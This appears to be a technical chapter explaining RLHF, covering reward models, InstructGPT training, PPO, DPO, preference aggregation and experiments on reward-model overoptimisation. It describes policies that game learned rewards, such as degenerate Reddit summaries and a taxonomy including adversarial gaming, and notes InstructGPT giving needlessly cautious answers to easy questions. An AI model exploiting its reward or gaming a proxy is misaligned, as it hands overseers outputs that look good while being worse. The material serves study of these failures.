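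ROUGE can still be a useful measure of models not trained to score well on it, since good summaries of the same text tend to share words. It works less well as a reward. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning on ROUGE scored highest on two versions of the measure, but people rated its summaries less readable than those of the other models they judged. The most readable summaries came from a model trained on a mixture of ROUGE and imitation.

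Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched the labeler's choice between two summaries from a supervised fine-tuned model about 57% of the time. For two summaries from the policy trained on human comparisons, that fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The larger reward model still matched labelers' choices on 62% of those pairs.

### Optimising each score harder

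Stiennon and colleagues compared the two scores as targets using best-of-n, which draws n responses from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. A larger n optimises the score harder without any training. They drew up to 2,048 summaries of a post from the SFT model, picked the best according to ROUGE or a reward model, and had labelers compare it with the Reddit author's summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and it seemed to fall much faster after the peak.

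The learned reward also failed when the researchers optimised it too strongly. In a separate test, they used reinforcement learning to train policies on an earlier version of the reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Summaries improved at first and then got worse, although the reward model predicted that people would like them more. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. Optimising a proxy past the point where the true objective begins to fall is called overoptimisation. Later experiments have measured how it depends on the size of the reward model and the amount of data.

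In one post, a 28-year-old man in San Jose wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. A normally trained policy summarised it in two plain sentences. The overoptimised policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with an obscene demand for change and the word "pls". It summarised posts about a broken fridge and a flatmate's rent in almost the same words, though the gist of each post was still recognisable. This policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from the SFT model, compared with 14 for the final version of the larger policy.

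Some of the reward models' weaknesses showed up even without hard optimisation. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model gave the improved version a higher score less than two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about 76% of the time. The smaller model usually gave a summary a higher score if "What should I do?" was added to the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. It may well have learned this from the many relationship posts in its training data. The reward models did detect other important errors, and the larger one almost always gave a summary a lower score if it swapped the people's roles.

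### Why people compare instead of scoring

Both studies trained their reward models on comparisons because people compare more consistently than they give absolute scores. To give a clip 6 out of 10, a person has to decide what a 6 means and stick to it for hundreds of clips, whereas someone comparing two clips only has to consider those two. Christiano and colleagues found consistent comparisons much easier to get than consistent scores, especially for the robot tasks, though they published no figures on this.

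In one test, a program supplied either the exact total reward of each clip or only which of two clips had the higher total. Exact totals contain more information, but comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely that the network had trouble fitting them. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

Scores can also be useful when outputs are hard to compare directly, and Stiennon and colleagues switched to the seven-point scale for news because the summaries varied so much in length. People also disagree about which summary is better. On one set of summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Agreement among researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed.

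Some disagreements come from differences in what people value, and more careful reading would not resolve them. A woman planning her wedding wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother and was having trouble with her bridesmaids. One summary covered both problems but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but left out most of the story. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those seven answers alone would score the inaccurate summary 0.29 higher, and no one could tell from that number that the labelers were weighing accuracy against coverage.

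For summaries, the researchers told labelers to rank accuracy above brevity and style when making that trade-off. OpenAI warned that the method cannot determine what behaviour should be desired, and that this would be harder to settle for tasks on which people disagree more. Its researchers soon had to write labeling instructions for InstructGPT, a general assistant whose users could ask for almost anything.

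## InstructGPT and the full training pipeline

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights and was only pretrained. It had learned to continue text, which is different from doing what the text asks. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog traveling back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments, presumably because a page with one assignment often contains others.

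In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and named the resulting models InstructGPT. They used the same three stages that Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries: supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning. But one reward model now had to score short stories, lists of baby names, explanations of code and replies to people who were feeling down.

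### Prompts and labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for people who agreed with them on the flags and rankings at least 75% of the time, so the contractors were more likely than a random group to judge responses as the researchers did.

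Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the models on OpenAI's website. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one user and removed personal information from the training prompts. The labelers had to write the first prompts themselves, because few customers had been typing instructions into GPT-3.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Written by customers | What labelers added |
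|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In the first stage, the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the labelers' example responses, going through the examples 16 times. The model's loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass, which is normally a reason to stop training. But people's ratings and the reward model's scores kept rising with more passes, so the researchers used the reward model's scores to choose which fine-tuned model to keep.

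The instructions for the second stage told labelers to judge responses by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. These aims can conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Labelers put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as what they really cared about. The reward model therefore learned a different order of priorities from the one used to grade the finished models. The researchers left for later work the harder question of when a model should refuse, and InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions.

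### Turning a language model into a reward model

At each position in a text, a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers that summarises the text so far. Its last layer, the output layer, converts this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the next-token probabilities. To make a reward model, the researchers replaced the output layer with a much smaller one that converts the list into a single number.

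The new layer multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. If the list were only (2, −1, 0.5) and the weights were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6, the reward would be 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.0. Training adjusts these weights and the rest of the network together. The network starts with what it learned about language in pretraining, which is probably why tens of thousands of prompts are enough to teach it to score responses.

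Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights even for the largest policy. A reward model with 175 billion weights could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable, and reinforcement learning with it required much more compute.

Ranking several responses at once takes less time than judging every pair separately. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The training program applies the Bradley–Terry loss to each pair and averages the results:

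loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ ln P(higher-ranked response preferred to lower-ranked one)

Suppose a labeler ranks four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 1.5, 0.9, 1.1 and −0.5. The model orders five of the six pairs correctly but scores C above B. That pair adds 0.80 to the total loss, more than any other. The average loss per pair is 0.38, and the next update will raise B's score relative to C's.

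At first, the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. A response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the network was trained on it eight times per pass, which made it easier to memorise. The researchers fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in the same update. This also reduced computation, because the network had to process each response only once. They dropped ties and shifted the rewards so that the labelers' own example responses scored 0 on average.

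### The training objective

In the third stage, the policy starts from a supervised fine-tuned model and training tries to maximise

objective = average of [r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ × average of ln π(z)

The first average is over customers' prompts x and the policy's responses y. It contains the reward r and the KL penalty from the summarisation experiments, with β set to 0.02. The second average is over passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data, and ln π(z) is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the passage. This is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so the term rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. The term's weight, γ, was 27.8.

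Ouyang and colleagues added the second term because their first policies did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this decline an "alignment tax". Training on eight pretraining passages for every response removed most of it. Raising β instead, to keep the policy closer to its starting point, greatly lowered the reward and never fully restored performance on the two reading tests they used for tuning.

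### One prompt through PPO

The program has to improve the objective by trying responses and learning from their scores. It can't use the method it uses for a prediction loss. It has no correct response to imitate, and because the response consists of separately drawn tokens, it can't calculate how a slight change to the weights would affect the reward through those draws. The researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had developed and tested on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

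Suppose the prompt is the question about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. The policy generates a response one token at a time, and the program records the probability of each token it draws. The reward model takes the prompt and the response and outputs a score of, say, 1.4. The program also computes the probability of the same response under the supervised fine-tuned model. If the policy's probability is 148 times as high, the logarithm of the ratio is 5 and the penalty is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, which leaves a reward of 1.3.

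To judge whether 1.3 is a good score for this prompt, PPO compares it with an estimate of the policy's expected score, which comes from another network called the value function. If the estimate is 0.8, the response has an advantage of 0.5. PPO makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The delivery robot that learned by REINFORCE had no such estimate, so even a late delivery through the park, with a reward of 6, made the robot more likely to choose the park again. InstructGPT's value function started as a copy of the reward model. It updates its estimate after each token, which lets PPO give more credit to the warning about kidney problems than to the greeting.

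PPO then changes the probabilities by a limited amount. For each token, let q be its new probability divided by the probability it had when the policy wrote the response. The quantity that PPO tries to raise is

min(q × A, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where A is the advantage and clip replaces any q below 0.8 with 0.8 and any q above 1.2 with 1.2. If the token "kidney" had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 before the update. It rises to 0.6 when the probability reaches 0.12 and then stays there, so PPO gains nothing by raising that token's probability further. If the advantage is negative, the gain stops once the probability has fallen to 0.08. The minimum matters when an update has moved a probability the wrong way. With an advantage of −0.5 and a q of 1.5, the formula takes −0.75 instead of −0.6, and PPO still has a reason to undo the mistake.

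A single batch of responses is a noisy sample, so a large step based on it can make the policy much worse. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the results so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result scored 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the limits above. Without any limit it averaged −0.39, because on one task the policy ended up much worse than random.

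Clipping compares the policy with its own version from the start of the current batch, so ten batches that each raised a token's probability by 20% would multiply it by about six. The KL penalty is still needed because it compares the policy with the supervised fine-tuned model throughout training. InstructGPT's policy generated 256,000 responses in 500 batches, about eight for each prompt.

### Results

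In 85% of comparisons, labelers preferred the responses of the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of GPT-3. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt that included examples of good answers, the figure fell to 71%. Labelers also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which is over 100 times as large.

The test prompts came from people already using early InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But results were similar on prompts customers had written for GPT-3. Labelers who had contributed no training data also preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

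Imitation explains part of the improvement. Labelers rated GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with examples, the supervised fine-tuned model, and the models trained with PPO. The largest InstructGPT beat the supervised model of the same size 73% of the time. As with the Reddit summaries, some of this gain may come from the labelers' additional work.

Labelers also checked responses to tasks whose answers should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising an article. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of these responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but it showed no clear improvement on tests of social bias. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but many more when asked to be toxic.

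Some of InstructGPT's mistakes seem to come from the reward. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, so labelers tended to favour cautious answers and the reward model learned to score caution highly even for easy questions. InstructGPT also accepted false premises. For example, it offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

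Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with largely the same method.

### The best possible policy

If PPO could run until the objective stopped rising, what policy would it reach? Without the pretraining term, there is an exact answer. For one prompt, the objective is

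J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where π_ref is the reference policy, here the supervised fine-tuned model. Now define a policy π* that multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β) and divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π*:

r(y) = β × ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × ln Z

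If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

J(π) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose there are only three possible answers to the ibuprofen question, and the reward model overrates the last of them.

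| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the risk and suggests asking a pharmacist | 1 | 0.30 | 0.516 | 0.168 |
| Says it's fine | 0 | 0.69 | 0.437 | 0.003 |
| Gives two pages of warnings about every painkiller | 2 | 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.830 |

For β = 1, the three products are 0.30 × e¹ = 0.815, 0.69 × e⁰ = 0.690 and 0.01 × e² = 0.074. Dividing each by their sum, 1.579, gives the fourth column, and the useful answer becomes the most likely. For β = 0.2, the exponents are five times as large, and the policy writes the two pages of warnings 83% of the time, compared with 1% for the reference model. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 3.55, compared with 0.15 at β = 1. Lowering β from 1 to 0.2 raises the expected reward from 0.61 to 1.83, but if the two pages of warnings are less useful than the reward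 model predicts, people will be worse off.

InstructGPT's β of 0.02 looks tiny by comparison. At the optimum, if one response scored just 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's would grow 148-fold. Such factors are less extreme for long texts than for single words, because making each of 50 tokens 10% more likely makes the whole response 117 times as likely. Training also stops after a fixed number of responses, probably well short of the optimum, and this may matter more than the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which training with an explicit penalty did no better on the true objective than stopping early at the same KL divergence.

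*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as an update of beliefs. The reference model gives the prior probability of each response, and the reward acts as evidence about which responses are good. Unlike the planning robot, which always took the road because 8.4 is more than 8.3, the optimal policy would keep using both routes and favour the better one by an amount that depends on β.

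### Training on preferences without a reward network

PPO needs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function, and it must generate new responses throughout training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs only the policy and the reference model. It starts from the equation that gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy.

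That equation has an awkward term, β × ln Z, because calculating Z would mean adding up every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. If people prefer response w to response l, the loss becomes

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(s_w − s_l)))], where s = β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

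This is the loss for training a reward model, with the policy's probabilities in place of the reward network's outputs. At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both values of s are 0 and the formula gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred response 148 times as likely as under the reference and the other response 1/148 as likely. The values of s are then 0.5 and −0.5, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the human would choose the preferred response.

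Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers the probability of the other. The update is stronger when the values of s put the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

The quantity s is an implicit reward. In the ibuprofen example at β = 1, computing s from the optimal policy and the reference gives 0.54, −0.46 and 1.54 for the three answers. These are the original rewards of 1, 0 and 2, each lowered by ln Z, which is 0.46. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function has a policy whose implicit reward matches it, apart from a shift that depends only on the prompt, as long as the reference gives every response some probability. The shift changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy.

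The subtitle of "Direct Preference Optimization" calls a language model "secretly a reward model", but this doesn't show that the model has a utility function. The model doesn't calculate the implicit reward s when it answers a question. Someone else has to calculate it by running both the model and the reference model and comparing their probabilities. The same calculation assigns an implicit reward to any other policy, including one that never learned from preferences.

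In tests on Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a separate comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. These experiments show that DPO works, but they are weak evidence that it works better than PPO, because the models had at most 6 billion weights and the only PPO model available for the dialogue test did no better than a model that had only been pretrained. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO mainly with simpler implementation and more stable training.

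A drawback of basic DPO is that it learns only from pairs that people compared earlier, whereas PPO gets scores for the responses that the policy currently writes. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent, which learned to rally forever after the comparisons stopped, suggests how a policy can move beyond its data. Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight decline in performance late in one of their training runs and asked whether it might be overoptimisation. DPO aims for the same optimum as RLHF, so the preferences are still a proxy even without a reward network.

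### One number for many people

Both methods assume that a single scale can represent what people prefer. Lambert argues in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that essentially none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions hold for the people who supply the comparisons. Their preferences are unstable, combine many qualities, and can be intransitive when the options are complex.

Even if each person were perfectly consistent, a group might not be. Suppose three labelers rank a brief answer, a thorough answer and a friendly answer:

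- The first prefers brief to thorough and thorough to friendly.
- The second prefers thorough to friendly and friendly to brief.
- The third prefers friendly to brief and brief to thorough.

Two out of three labelers prefer the brief answer to the thorough one, two out of three prefer the thorough answer to the friendly one, and two out of three prefer the friendly answer to the brief one. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because they form a cycle. A Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts that the labelers will split evenly on each pair. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally in 1950 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy a few basic conditions of fairness.

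Optimisation can turn a modest majority preference into a nearly uniform policy. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer blunt feedback and 40% prefer gentle feedback. The reward model will score blunt feedback ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. If the reference policy produces both kinds equally often, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives blunt feedback 60% of the time. At β = 0.02, blunt feedback becomes about 600 million times as likely as gentle feedback, so the 40% almost never get what they want. Even at β = 1, people get blunt or gentle feedback at random, because the policy has no information about which kind each person prefers.

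A reward model can partly handle differences in what people want, because it scores each response given the prompt, where users can state their preferences. If a user writes "be gentle, this is my first story", the model can learn to score gentle feedback higher for that prompt. A single score still can't suit everyone when users don't mention their preferences, or when people disagree about what response anyone should get.

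Another reply is that the reward can be useful without representing humanity. Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have trained InstructGPT on the preferences of a particular group of labelers, whose judgements were also influenced by the researchers' instructions and customers' prompts. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, about a fifth were Filipino and a fifth Bangladeshi, and three-quarters were under 35. To test how far one group's judgements carry over to another, the researchers split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. A shared scale evidently captures much of what labelers prefer, at least when the same company has hired and trained them.

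The reward model's 72.4% accuracy was close to the 72.6% rate at which labelers agreed with each other, but that doesn't mean the model had learned all it could. A model that always predicted the majority's choice could be right up to about 84% of the time if labelers split unevenly on every pair, but only about 73% of the time if they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest. The difference matters because noise and real disagreement call for different remedies, which are hard to choose between because most of OpenAI's comparisons came from a single labeler.

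Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, and giving more weight to members of a minority when a text particularly affects them. Someone would still have to choose the groups and the weights. Lambert and others have proposed social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences, as a guide for these decisions. Arrow's theorem still allows some voting rules to be better than others, and a developer who averages labelers' choices has already adopted a voting rule, perhaps without noticing. The objection therefore weakens the case for treating the learned reward as a measure of human values much more than it weakens the claim that the reward made InstructGPT more useful to the people who tested it.

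### The pipeline in 2026

Developers still collect preferences, but for fewer purposes. Lambert says developers use them when a task has no right answer, such as choosing the better of two poems. For mathematics and code, much of the reinforcement learning now uses verifiable rewards, which come from checking a final answer or running tests. DPO is also a standard option, and researchers continue to modify PPO. For example, *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from PPO and aims to remove its clipping.

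Some preference pairs no longer need a human judge. To teach a model to obey a request for lowercase text, a developer can generate one response with that request in the prompt and another without it. A short program then marks the response with no capital letters as preferred. Models also compare responses in place of people. Human judgements are still used, but they are expensive. Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000 and says companies throw away much of the first batches while they and their suppliers work out what they want.

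Outsiders know less about these judgements than they did about InstructGPT's. OpenAI published its full instructions to the InstructGPT labelers and later deleted them, and companies seldom release such documents now. OpenAI does publish a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but Lambert notes that hardly anyone outside the companies can check whether the labelers' judgements reflect such a description, or whether the trained model reflects those judgements.

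## Experiments that measure how a learned reward fails

As Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries harder against a reward model, their labelers saw the summaries improve and then get worse. Measuring that rise and fall precisely for many reward models would take a very large number of human comparisons, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human labelers.

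### A reward model in place of people

This gold reward model has 6 billion weights and comes from the InstructGPT project. The researchers treated its score as the true objective, so they could find the true value of any response by running the model once.

A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and set aside 10% for testing. They used the rest to train smaller reward models, the proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion weights. Like human labels, the comparisons told the proxies only which response in each pair was preferred.

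The researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and recorded both scores throughout. The policy usually had 1.2 billion weights. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million weights, best-of-n kept these answers:

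| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can only go up as n grows, because a larger sample contains more responses to choose from. The gold score fluctuates on a single prompt, but its average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

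### The shape of the curve

To draw that curve, the researchers needed a measure of how far each method had moved the policy. They used the KL divergence from the starting policy, which has an exact formula for best-of-n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation uses u, the fraction of all possible responses that have a lower proxy score than a given response. If there are no ties, best-of-n multiplies the given response's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n draws could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n keeps. The average of ln u over those responses is −1/n, which gives the formula.

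The divergence is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 11.00 − 1.00 = 10.00 for n = 60,000, so drawing 60 times as many responses adds only about 4.1.

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R is easiest to describe in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

- Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The numbers α and β come from fitting the curves to the data, and they differ between the two methods and between proxies. A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β means the improvement ends sooner. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which OpenAI's papers also call β.)

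The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β × ln d, which reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. Best-of-n loses its whole gain when d reaches twice its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does when d reaches e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak.

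With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten draws. The gold score hardly changes between 10 and 1,000 draws, so stopping somewhat early or late makes little difference to it.

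The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after testing n only up to 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. The formula for reinforcement learning is less trustworthy for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. The researchers tried alternatives without this problem, but they predicted the rest of the curve less well or needed an extra parameter.

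The same KL divergence corresponds to different amounts of optimisation in reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence to reach its peak gold score, and far more again to lower that score. Best-of-n only selects among responses that the starting policy already writes, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last, and some of the resulting changes affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL limit of 10, for example, is therefore meaningful only for a particular method.

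### Bigger reward models, more comparisons and bigger policies

As proxies grew larger, β fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of weights. In the best-of-n formula, halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the peak's height. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, so a larger proxy helped only by making the peak later and higher.

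More comparisons also helped, but the researchers found no simple formula for how much. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training several times on the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. A reward model that always predicts 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss on held-out pairs to 0.686, four passes through the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The gold scores showed the same pattern.

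The gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because its responses were better to begin with. These results are somewhat reassuring, since a bigger policy might have found the proxy's mistakes sooner, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

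More surprisingly, a KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence but left the gold score at that divergence unchanged. The penalty acted like early stopping, making training settle at a gold score and KL divergence that an unpenalised run would have passed through. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's clipping, which limits how fast the policy changes, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

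### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The formulas describe the fall but don't explain it, so Gao and colleagues turned to a classification of Goodhart effects that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. We can illustrate its four types with the question about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets.

**Regressional** failure occurs because the score is partly quality and partly random error, so an answer with a very high score is probably good but also probably has an error in its favor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

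An **extremal** failure occurs when the proxy tracks quality among ordinary answers but not among extreme ones. If the answers in the training data run from one sentence to three paragraphs, and the longer ones are better, a reward model may learn that length is good. Optimisation then produces two-page answers made up of warnings, although the training data contained no comparisons between answers that long. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

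A failure is **causal** when the proxy and quality are correlated but neither causes the other. For example, careful writers tend to mention a pharmacist and to get the facts right. A policy that learns to add "ask your pharmacist" to a wrong answer gets a higher score without correcting the answer.

**Adversarial.** *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes this category as someone or something deliberately gaming the proxy. A policy would do this if it learned how the reward model scores text and wrote its answers to exploit that.

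Only the regressional type has a simple formula. Suppose that the proxy score is X + Z, where X is the gold score and Z is an independent error. Both have an average of 0 and follow normal distributions. Then the expected gold score of a response whose proxy score is c is

E[X | X + Z = c] = c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1, and one with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. This makes sense because X and Z then have identical distributions, so on average each accounts for half of any total. If the error has three times the variance of the gold score, the fraction drops to a quarter.

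Under regressional effects of this kind, the expected gold score rises in a straight line at a positive fraction of the proxy score's rate, however high the proxy score goes. These effects can make the gold curve shallower than the proxy curve, but they can't make it turn down. A developer who relies on the proxy will therefore gain less than the proxy score indicates, but will still do better on average by raising it.

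Since the measured curves do turn down, either the errors have a different distribution or another effect is involved. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal. As optimisation continues, the policy's responses become less like those in the comparisons, and the proxy's scores for them become less reliable. They attribute most of β to this, and the difference between α and the slope of the proxy's own score to regressional effects. On this reading, a larger proxy has a smaller β because it scores unfamiliar text more reliably.

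That interpretation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Fitting a curve with two coefficients can't show that each coefficient has its own cause. Causal effects would look much like regressional ones in these data, and the researchers doubted that their models were capable of adversarial strategies. They cautioned that the formulas might not hold for models that are. Today's models are far more capable than the GPT-3 models they used.

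### Rare but enormous errors

The straight-line result depends on errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also treats the measure as the goal plus an error, but considers other error distributions as well. With normal errors, the Goodhart effect is weak. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

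Suppose that a response's score is its quality plus an error, that quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that a response scores 100. If the errors are normal with the same standard deviation, our best estimate of its quality is about 50, even though such a high quality is extremely improbable. If the errors follow a power law, it is much more likely that the response is ordinary and the error is about 100. A score of 3 could easily reflect real quality, so the best responses to choose in this case are those with moderately high scores.

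A KL penalty does not necessarily keep the policy away from such errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Kwa and colleagues titled *Catastrophic Goodhart: Regularizing RLHF with KL Divergence Does Not Mitigate Heavy-Tailed Reward Misspecification*. A short calculation shows how the penalty can fail. Take a policy that behaves exactly like the reference policy 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time gives a response with an error so large that the reference policy would almost never produce one like it.

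| Chance of such an error under the reference policy | KL divergence of the new policy | Size of the error, if normal | Size of the error, if power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.08 | 4.8 | 1,000 |
| One in a trillion | 0.22 | 7.0 | 1,000,000 |

Under the power law used here, the chance of an error larger than r is 1/r². The policy gives these responses 1% of the time, so they raise its average reward by a hundredth of the error. With normal errors, the policy in the second row gains 0.07 in reward for a KL divergence of 0.22, so a penalty of strength 1 would outweigh the gain. With power-law errors, it gains 10,000 for the same divergence. Making the share much smaller than 1% brings the divergence close to zero and still leaves a large gain, so no fixed penalty strength rules the strategy out. In the 1% case, 99% of the responses are the same as before, and the true quality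 has hardly changed.

The calculation shows that a small KL divergence guarantees little by itself, because the divergence depends on probabilities and not on how wrong the reward is. It does not establish that the errors of real reward models follow a power law, and those errors have a maximum size, since a model with a maximum response length can write only finitely many responses.

### Good proxies that still mislead

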